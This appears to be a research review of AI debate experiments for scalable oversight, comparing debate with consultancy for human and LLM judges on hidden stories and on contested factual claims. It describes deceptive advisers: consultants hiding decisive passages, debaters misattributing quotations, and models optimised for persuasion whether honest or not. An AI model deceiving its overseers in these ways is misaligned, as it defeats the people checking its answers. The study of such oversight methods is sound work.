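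| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The main result is the 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 20 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a large one.

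Timing also complicates the comparison, because debates began in February 2023 but the researchers only developed the consultancy baseline in June, and the participants changed in between. When the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained significant, though barely (p = 0.0487). That adjustment doesn't account for practice. Participants already had plenty of experience with debates when they were still learning to handle a consultant, which may have widened the gap.

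No judge could be expected to score 100%, because some of the questions were faulty. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it a toss-up in 10% of cases and leaned towards the other answer in 3%. Counting each toss-up as half right gives a ceiling on accuracy of about 92.5%, and judges of human debates scored 8.5 points below that. The true ceiling may be higher, since a debater can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended even while disagreeing with it.

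Some judges were much better than others. The top half each scored at least 90%, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. Both belonged to the research team, so their record is better evidence of what careful, highly motivated judges can do than of what ordinary judges would do.

Judges did better in debates even though debates were only 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent who knows the story can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to back up every claim with quotations.

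Consultancy looks worse by judge score than by its 74% accuracy. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average judge scored below that in every format except human debate, because judges lost points for extra rounds and for being confidently wrong. In human debates, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 in human consultancies. Even in debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

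### How the judges went wrong

The researchers went through every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen in each format, and tagged it with one or more causes. The most common were:

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | not applicable |
| Honest adviser didn't present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
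| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest adviser played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |

With so few sessions, each one accounts for about four percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The most important result is in the first row, where dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Judges had some ability to spot dishonest consultants, but their main weakness was that they didn't know what those consultants were leaving out.

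The question of why the spy Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans shows how this happens. A judge got it right after a debate. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The consultant opened with a long plot summary and quoted Pashkov's remark about favouring disturbances near the United States. The judge replied "go for it" and stayed at 50%. With no opponent to bring up the invoice that Pashkov had planted, this judge eventually got the question wrong.

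Participants met to discuss such failures, and both sides developed tactics. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or to give the consultant their own account of the opposing case and demand evidence against it. Dishonest consultants learned to claim that the story contained nothing in favour of the other answer, or to seem cooperative when the judge became suspicious. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the crucial passage. Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when the consultant can draw on much more material than a short story. That seems right, since the judge would have far more places to look.

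The mistakes in debates look easier to fix. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped after the first round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could correct the judge's latest reasoning. A rule requiring one more round would prevent that. Honest debaters who overlooked good evidence could also improve with practice. Their opponents would presumably improve too, and the study can't show who would gain more.

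Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the study, sounded less optimistic in a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he saw no easy fix that would make the method really robust. The debaters had come in for several hours a week over several months, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

Michael and colleagues saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had found in physics debates. Lying was also less of a problem than it might have been. Judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although they hadn't been told to. This occasionally hurt debaters who were defending the correct answer, because they sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help.

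### Why GPT-4 showed no gap

With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate may have failed to help partly because GPT-4 offered little new evidence and the two sides rarely engaged with each other's arguments. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. Repeats made up 35% of the text it quoted in debates and 26% in consultancies, compared with 3% and 2% for people. Judges complained that they couldn't reliably get it to produce new quotations. They also gave its debates an average of 1.6 out of 5 for how well the two sides answered each other's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debates.

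GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was an honest one, whereas with human consultants they did better when the consultant was honest. GPT-4's clumsy lies exposed it, but judges who caught no lie could still suspect one. Some judges found that if they asked GPT-4 about the other answer, or for a summary of the whole story, it would often reveal which answer was correct. Adding an opponent can help little when the consultant is this bad at deceiving judges.

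Michael and colleagues see a trend in these figures. When the advisers are skilled people instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy is higher in debate (84% compared with 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% compared with 80%), as one would expect if debate becomes more useful as advisers become more capable. But neither difference is statistically significant. The advisers also differed in more than skill, because GPT-4's developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it a poor liar. Later experiments tested the trend more directly by varying how persuasive the LLM advisers were.

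### What changed between the null and positive results

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons their study succeeded where the earlier ones had not. Parrish's judges could skim the story and may have paid little attention to the arguments, whereas Michael's judges couldn't see it and had to rely on the debaters. An open-ended debate may also keep debaters more honest, since an opponent can challenge any claim in the next round. A judge who can ask questions can clear up a misunderstanding before reaching a verdict. The debaters were probably more skilled as well, and the judges had months of practice.

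All of these are plausible, but the studies changed them together, and what evidence there is on each one separately is thin:

- **More rounds.** Parrish's two-turn study tested the effect of a rebuttal and found none, though its judges could see the story. Michael's judges often went wrong after stopping at one round, but the analysis of mistakes doesn't count how often judges stopped there and were right. With LLMs as both debaters and judges, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates.
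- **Questions from the judge.** Pilot debates without them were more confusing, but no controlled comparison measured their effect on accuracy.
- **Quotation.** Parrish's judges had this too, and could click on a snippet to see it in context. It was the only form of help that improved their accuracy, so it can't explain the difference between the studies by itself.
- **Skilled debaters.** Human debates beat GPT-4 debates by six points, which could easily be chance, and no experiment put freelance writers and competitive debaters through the same format.

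The two studies also used different baselines, which makes their results less contradictory than they look. Parrish and colleagues gave judges snippets from both sides and tested whether adding arguments helped. Michael and colleagues compared two advisers with one, and had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Arguments could add little once a judge has the right quotations, and two opposing advisers could still be better than one at finding those quotations.

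The positive result also comes from a single kind of question, a caveat Julian Michael repeated in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to keep the story hidden and remove one feature at a time. Detecting a drop from 84% to 74% with 80% probability would take about 250 sessions per condition. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year, from the first pilots to the final results, to complete a study of 413 sessions.

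## Language models debating a story the judge cannot read

In the 2023 study with hidden stories, GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were no more accurate when two copies of it debated than when one copy advised them. Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison soon afterwards, using GPT-4-Turbo, carefully tested prompts and a method for selecting each adviser's most persuasive draft. This time human judges did better with debate, choosing the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The main test began in December 2023, so its debaters were far less capable than current models.

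### The main test

The 21 human judges answered 47 questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In every condition, the session lasted three rounds and the advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could quote from the story. The conditions differed in the number of advisers and in who questioned them.

| Condition | Advisers | Who asked questions between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody |
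| Interactive debate | Two | The human judge |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The human judge |

The test produced 953 judgements, or about 240 per condition and 20 per question. Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The interactive result would be weak evidence by itself, because it is only just significant and different people's judgements of the same question aren't fully independent.

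The result is more convincing because of seven smaller experiments the researchers ran in the weeks before the main test, with different models, prompts and argument lengths. Judges scored between 86% and 92% in static debate across all the experiments, and they scored higher with debate than with consultancy every time the researchers compared the two.

The 60% baseline for unaided judges comes from a separate experiment in January 2024, in which judges saw only the question and the two answers for 24 questions that weren't part of the main test. With so few questions, a handful of guessable ones could shift the baseline by several points. That could hardly explain the 28-point difference between unaided judges and judges of debates, though the exact size of debate's benefit is uncertain.

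Consultancy did worse because of the sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues describe results with honest consultants as quite similar to results in debate. If that means judges were right in about 88% of those sessions, then dishonest consultants must have fooled them about 32% of the time to bring overall accuracy down to 78%. In the earlier study, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while plain GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

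Julian Michael, who led that earlier study, says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that frontier models debated and persuaded very well when prompted appropriately. The comparison with his own results is consistent with this, although the two studies also used different judges and questions.

Individual judges varied more in consultancy than in debate, again because of the dishonest consultants, whom some judges resisted much better than others. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire during the trial runs, 12 found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

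### Why questions from the judge didn't help

Khan and colleagues tested whether a judge's questions improve accuracy, which Michael and colleagues had not measured. Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since a judge's questions can direct the debaters to whatever seems most uncertain.

When the researchers reviewed the debates that judges got wrong, they found an honest debater failing to address the judge's concern in only 5% of them, or about three debates. This doesn't support the possible explanation that the debaters ignored the questions.

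The explanation that accuracy was already as high as it could go doesn't fit either, because the researchers had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. When they pooled the verdicts of several judges on the same question, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%, so the debates contained more useful evidence than a single judge usually found in them.

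A better explanation is that the opponent was already challenging the weak points a judge would ask about. A debater who has read the story knows where the other side's case is weak, whereas the judge has to guess. If so, questions should matter more in consultancy, where there is no opponent, and some indirect evidence suggests they do. Accuracy in debate was the same with and without questions, but debate's advantage over consultancy was much less decisive in the interactive version. This suggests that judges did somewhat better against a consultant when they asked the questions themselves than when GPT-4-Turbo asked on their behalf. In a separate test with LLM judges, extra rounds of questioning improved accuracy in consultancy, but extra rounds of debate did not improve accuracy.

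The transcripts also show how good questions can help a judge. In one consultancy, the consultant had to argue that a man called Conners was upset with his colleague Bridges because a senator had told Conners off. The judge first asked for any passage that mentioned a senator, then asked whether the story showed the senator telling Conners off. The consultant admitted that the text described no direct confrontation, and the judge rejected the answer with 85% confidence.

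Questions could still have a modest effect in debate. With about 240 judgements in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is around six percentage points either way. The judges also had only two chances to ask questions, while those in the earlier study could keep asking until they were satisfied.

### How far to trust a confident judge

Judges had to give their chosen answer a probability between 55% and 95%. These probabilities were informative. In static debates, 65% of judgements had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

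That result also shows how accurate the less confident judgements were. Let $x$ be the accuracy of the 35% that the researchers discarded. Since overall accuracy was 88%,

$$0.65 \times 0.94 + 0.35\,x = 0.88$$

which gives $x \approx 0.77$. Judges had given these answers between 55% and 70%, so they were right more often than they expected to be. Khan and colleagues found the same underconfidence in both static and interactive debate. The 95% limit explains some of it, because a judge who was certain had no way to say so, but it can't explain underconfidence among judges who chose 60%.

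Michael and colleagues had found the opposite. In their debates between humans, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. The later judges' calibration training may explain part of this difference.

For oversight, underconfidence is the safer error. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert or another panel, though some of that checking would be unnecessary. With overconfident judges, the developer would accept wrong answers without warning. Debate was more accurate than consultancy wherever the researchers set the threshold, and its judges' probabilities were also better calibrated.

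Pooling verdicts is an alternative to discarding them. The researchers added up different judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, which raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript on the same question, so pooling could cancel out individual judges' lapses and occasional weak performances by honest debaters. The researchers don't know which mattered more. Pooling also requires up to about six human verdicts per question, which makes an already expensive method several times more expensive.

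### What went wrong

Judges gave 161 wrong verdicts, roughly 105 in consultancies and 57 in debates. For each one, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then tagged the error with one or more causes.

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | not applicable |
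| Honest adviser chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't respond adequately to the opponent | not applicable | 26% |
| Quotations couldn't easily show that the right answer was right | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | not applicable |

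In consultancy, the judge usually failed to uncover what the consultant was hiding. One question asked why nobody in a town knew who Haron Gorka was. The right answer was that he was a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. The judge asked whether he might be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the text didn't support the idea that the townspeople knew of any such visitor, and kept quoting locals who had never heard of Gorka. It left out a line in which a character describes travelling between the stars from a home near Canopus. The judge chose the false-name answer with 55% confidence.

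Both this judge and the one in the Conners case asked sensible questions. In the Conners case, the wrong answer included a specific event, so the judge could insist on seeing evidence of it. Here the judge needed evidence for the other answer, and the only adviser who could supply it had been told to argue against that answer.

In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater didn't use a decisive passage that was available, or kept repeating the same quotation. One such debate was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator discover that they are both aliens. Paul says he is looking for sources of meat, and the narrator says he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the line about tourists and claimed that Paul had said it. The honest debater correctly objected that the narrator had said it. A slightly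 longer quotation would have shown this, but the honest debater offered no evidence and repeated Paul's line about meat in all three rounds.

The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the page had highlighted the line about tourists as a genuine quotation. The quotation was genuine, but the software can't show the judge who said it.

In another debate, the honest debater handled a similar trick well. The dishonest side quoted a boy called Eddie explaining isotopes and claimed he was teaching his friend Teena during a hike. The honest side quoted Teena's mother asking for the explanation and pointed out that Eddie gave it after the hike, over dinner. The judge assigned the right answer a probability of 85%.

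Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. The table supports this, although the researchers knew the right answers when they did the tagging, which makes a decisive quotation easier to spot. More capable models would not necessarily produce better verdicts, because the dishonest debater would improve too.

### Making the debaters more persuasive

The researchers tested this by creating debaters of varying skill and measuring whether judges became more or less accurate as the debaters' skill increased. LLMs judged these debates because the experiment needed far more verdicts than people could have provided.

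The experiments used best-of-N sampling to make a debater more persuasive without retraining it. In each round, the debater writes N drafts of its argument, where N is at most 32. A second model, which hasn't read the story, plays the judge. It sees each draft beside a stock reply from the other side and estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. The debater submits the draft with the highest estimate.

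Neither the debater nor the model picking the drafts is told which answer is correct. The model picks whichever draft sounds most convincing, whether the debater is defending the truth or a falsehood, which makes the process a mild version of training models to win debates. The researchers also had a model criticise a draft so that the debater could rewrite it, but this helped less than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of computing.

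To compare skill, they held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this selection. Each pair debated the same 291 questions twice, swapping sides, so neither debater could gain from having the easier answers. The researchers turned the results into **Elo ratings**, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the predicted share of debates that the first one wins is

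$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Averaged over three LLM judges, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 choosing from four had a rating of 79. With a 62-point lead, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 59% of their debates, compared with 50% if the ratings were equal.

A high rating says nothing about whether a debater helps the judge find the truth. To measure that, the researchers gave each debater two further ratings, one for when it defends right answers, $E^C$, and one for when it defends wrong ones, $E^I$. When two copies of the same debater meet, the predicted accuracy is the chance that the copy with the right answer wins:

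$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

If a debater is equally persuasive on both sides, the judge is right half the time. The judge is right 64% of the time when the truth has a 100-point advantage, and 76% of the time when it has a 200-point advantage.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. As expected from the ratings, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. As the 2018 proposal had assumed, lying was harder than telling the truth on these questions, and it became relatively harder as both sides improved.

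In consultancy, by contrast, choosing among more drafts helped dishonest consultants persuade judges more than it helped honest ones, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. This would help explain why selection had opposite effects in the two formats. A misleading draft that persuades a judge with no other source of information may fail when an opponent can quote the passage it leaves out.

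The debate result calls for some caution because the model that picked the drafts, GPT-4-Turbo, was usually also the judge. The relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker when a different model picked the drafts. But two other LLM judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters, so the relationship didn't depend on using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The more skilled debaters also used more genuine quotations, and longer ones. They may therefore have been more persuasive partly because they were better at finding evidence, which would help the judge. Debaters who became more persuasive through style or emotional appeal might have a different effect.

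Another complication was that debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded instead of lying, even when instructed not to concede, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. The researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers and by revising their prompts to increase win rates rather than judge accuracy. A prompt that made dishonest debaters concede would have raised accuracy while making them worse at debating.

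There is much less evidence from human judges. In one further experiment, they gave 519 verdicts on sessions with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They were less accurate in these debates than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, as expected from the LLM results. But they were about equally accurate with both models, even though the LLM judges had rated the two models 139 points apart, more than twice the difference between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues think this suggests that people and LLMs find different things persuasive. Results from three models on different sets of questions can't establish that human accuracy rises steadily with debating skill.

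### Dependence on verified quotations

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They used an LLM judge to test how much this evidence mattered. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but couldn't use the quotation tool, because lying became easier. More surprisingly, accuracy was much higher when debaters could submit only quotations than when they could also argue.

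In that test, the prose helped the dishonest side. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who benefited from extracts of the story but not from the accompanying arguments. Nobody tested the 21 human judges with quotations alone, so some of the benefit attributed to debate's back-and-forth may come from having two opposed advisers choose the quotations. The researchers kept the arguments because a bare list of quotations is hard for people to read and because language models normally explain themselves in prose.

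Kenton and colleagues call the task extractive, meaning debaters can find the answer in the text and quote the relevant lines. Many questions that matter for oversight aren't like this. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics as they used the story here. They leave open whether the method would work on a scientific question, where the evidence could be a whole body of published research. A capable model may also know from its training that something is true without being able to point to a source, and a quotation tool can't verify that kind of knowledge.

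## Judges who already hold a view on the claim

When the story is hidden from judges, they can't have an opinion about it in advance, but people who oversee AI systems will often already have views on the subject. This could make them prone to belief bias, which Irving and colleagues gave in 2018 as one reason debate might fail with human judges.

Two studies tested this problem by having people judge real-world factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm opinions. Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, where many participants were probably partly guessing. Both teams asked judges for their view before any adviser spoke and again at the end.

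### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues recruited judges from Prolific users who lived in the United States, spoke English and had told the site whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 650 completed a survey about where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. The researchers shortlisted 158, partly for clear and consistent answers, and kept 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They counted people as sceptics if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Because the researchers chose judges with definite views, the results may not apply to undecided people.

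The judges then assessed claims related to the survey questions they had answered. One claim, which is false, was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently improves the outlook for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Another was that talking can release droplets that stay in the air for eight to fourteen minutes.

In each session, the judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either one consultant or two debaters, all copies of GPT-4o, and had to write a comment of at least 50 characters in each round. At the end, the judge marked the claim again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision. A session took about 11 minutes.

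The researchers gave the advisers web pages to cite, including reliable sources that supported the true version of a claim and misinformation that supported the false one. The judges couldn't read these pages. Lying was probably easier than in the experiments with stories, because a dishonest adviser could cite a real page that supported the false version, whereas no passage in the stories states that the wrong answer is right. A link shows only that somebody has published a claim, so it doesn't help a judge who can't assess the publisher.

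Judges were right in 70.1% of debates. Across COVID-19 and climate claims, they were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Those two figures average about 10, so the 4-point advantage was presumably on climate claims.

Rahman and colleagues compare the two belief groups using odds ratios. A mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's in consultancy and 1.10 times a sceptic's in debate. Combined with the figures above, these imply roughly the following accuracy on COVID-19 claims:

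| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 64% | 69% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges did about equally well with debate, although the data don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Mainstream judges gained more from debate mainly because they did worse with a consultant. That is surprising and may be a coincidence, since the gap between the groups in consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The difference in how much debate helped each group was not significant either (p = 0.13), so the data don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

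A sceptic isn't necessarily wrong about a particular claim, either. Someone can believe the virus came from a laboratory and still be right about how long droplets stay in the air. The labels describe a general attitude to the pandemic, and a judge's first answer is a better guide to what they believed about the claim.

### Confidence after one adviser or two

The difference between the two formats is clearer in the confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues treated each rating as the judge's probability of being right and calculated Brier scores, for which lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

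| Format | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |

Judges started out slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. After a debate they were slightly better, and after a consultancy they were much worse. Their confidence after a consultancy had little to do with whether they were right, and those who gave high ratings were badly overconfident.

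The advisers' tactics may help explain this, since a judge who has seen evidence on both sides has some reason to be cautious. The researchers had two LLMs look for persuasion strategies in the arguments, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence for 67% of claims in debate, compared with 43% to 56% in consultancy. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats.

Some of debate's advantage could, however, come from better and more experienced judges. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges completed an average of about nine debates each.

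Before hearing from any adviser, the judges in the debates had about the same Brier scores as those in the consultancies, so the chosen 51 don't seem to have known more about COVID-19. They could still have been better at weighing arguments. If the researchers had assigned formats in random order, practice would have affected both equally.

### An item about supersonic flight

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics, and a more general pair for each topic. The general pair comes first. For supersonic flight, participants choose between these two:

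- People have developed aircraft that can travel at or above the speed of sound.
- People have not been able to develop aircraft that do this reliably.

The participant then chooses between two specific statements and rates their confidence. The official right answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other statement is that the country funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight but later decided it wasn't viable.

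The researchers designed each wrong specific statement to follow naturally from the wrong general one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked would find it odd for a government to ban them. Across the experiments with people, participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time, so the general beliefs partly influenced the answers but did not determine them.

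In one version of the debate that follows, the debater with the right answer says that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and that the United States had prohibited supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. Its opponent replies that the research programmes never produced a reliable commercial aircraft, and that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can dismiss this reply immediately, but other judges must decide which debater is inventing facts. They see no sources, and the researchers have told them not to look anything up.

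The item also shows how hard such statements are to write. By the honest debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, so there was probably no existing market to hold back. The answer marked wrong is also partly true, since the American government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971. Carro and colleagues based their true statements on reliable sources, but no subject experts checked the pairs. If other items have similar faults, even a well-informed judge would sometimes choose the answer marked wrong.

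### Separating learning from prior knowledge

A judge who gets the supersonic question right after a debate may have learned the answer from the debaters or may have known about Concorde for decades. To tell these apart, researchers can compare each judge's final answer with their first one:

$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{accuracy before} + \text{share who switch to right} - \text{share who switch to wrong}$$

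For the 92 people in the basic debate condition, this gives 41.30% + 20.65% − 4.35%, or about 57.6%. So 53 people were right at the end, but 34 of them had been right from the start. The debate moved 19 people to the right answer and four away from it.

If the effect of debate had been random, those 23 changes would probably have split more evenly. The improvement is statistically significant even after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). The table separates participants by whether they had chosen the right general statement.

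| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| All consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
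| All debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.65% | 4.35% |

In consultancy, 34 of the 80 participants changed their answers, 16 for the better and 18 for the worse. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, which makes consultancy look harmless if one compares only the averages. More participants changed their answers with a single adviser than with two opposed ones, but they seem to have followed the single adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

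The judges' average confidence also rose, from 57% to 73% after a consultancy and from 58% to 68% after a debate. For an overseer, the consultancy result is worse than if the judges had learned nothing, because they were no more accurate but would have been less likely to ask for a second opinion.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that people improved after debate. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, which could be due to chance with so few people, and the debate group had started ten points behind.

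Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people who began with the wrong general belief, compared with nine points among everyone else. The first group had more room to improve, and if some of them were guessing, a second guess would tend to bring their accuracy closer to 50%. Neither group's improvement is statistically significant by itself after correction. After the debate, the first group was still right only 44% of the time.

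Judgements made with high confidence after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included the participants who later held group discussions, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those at 85 or above. Only 27.6% of judgements met the higher threshold. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, 94% of judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right. The difference may reflect the stories' verified quotations or the judges' calibration training, and the two confidence scales aren't quite equivalent.

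### Whether the lesson carries over to a related claim

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different part of the same topic. After a debate about the American ban, for instance, a participant might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can work this out, but remembering only that a ban existed may not be enough.

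Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one after the debate. The difference is not statistically significant, and the second question may have been easier for some participants. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the question under debate. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison runs from 13 points lower on the related question to 15 points higher, so the data are also consistent with a large loss in accuracy.

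The results by prior belief fit their interpretation that the debates mainly taught people a basic fact they had been missing. People with the wrong general belief went from 31% to 48%, while those with the right one stayed about the same (73% and 71%). The design favoured this kind of learning because the debaters had to argue in line with the general statements. A debate only about the details of aviation law might not teach a judge anything about air crashes.

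### Discussion among judges

Some participants then discussed the debate with each other before answering a third time. The discussion made almost no difference to accuracy. Among 127 people who talked in small groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%.

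It's unclear whether the discussion could have helped much. Everyone in a room had read the same debate and agreed not to look anything up, so the only information people could add was what they already knew, and some of that was wrong.

In the mixed condition, 105 participants each chatted with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each model a made-up demographic profile and didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to. Since the models defended opposite statements, the chat was closer to a second short debate than to a conversation among judges. Accuracy went from 50.5% at the start to 54.3% after the main debate and 57.1% after the chat, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Confidence again rose by five points during the chat.

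Everyone in these two groups also read a debate before talking to anyone, so their results add evidence about debate itself. Debate improved accuracy by 16 points in the basic condition, 11 in the human groups and four in the mixed groups. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points from the basic condition, which was the smallest of the three groups.

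### Votes calculated afterwards

The researchers also tested what would have happened if judges had voted. They put 216 participants from the existing sessions into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate, and counted how often the majority was right. In a second version, they gave more weight to votes from confident judges.

| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
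|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements are statistically significant after correction (p = .028), and 65.3% is the highest human accuracy with any method in the study. The weighting contributed little. It gave the right answer for two more groups than a simple majority did, both before and after the debate, so the gain was 14 groups with or without weighting.

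The gain of 19 points is larger than the 13 points by which the same 216 people improved individually. This doesn't mean that voting helped them learn more. If three judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When each judge is right with probability $p = 0.46$, the group's vote is right about 44% of the time, and at $p = 0.60$ it is right about 65% of the time. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong, and more accurate when they are usually right. The debate raised the average judge's accuracy from just below 50% to well above it, so voting lowered the starting figure and raised the final one.

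The same formula helps explain why pooling verdicts improved accuracy so much in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would have a correct majority 96% of the time, about what pooling achieved. Those judges had read different transcripts, whereas in the groups of three here, one deceptive argument could have misled all three judges.

Voting works badly when most of a group share a false belief. In half of the 72 groups, at least two of the three members had chosen the wrong general statement. When votes were weighted by confidence, 19.4% of these groups were right before the debate and 44.4% after it, compared with 72.2% and 86.1% of the other groups. An overseer who appointed three judges without checking their beliefs could get either kind of group.

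### Comparing the two studies

The studies measure the benefit of debate differently, so their findings about who benefits more are not directly comparable. Rahman and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and report a larger benefit for judges with mainstream views. Carro and colleagues compare a judge's answers before and after a debate and report a larger benefit for judges who began with the wrong belief.

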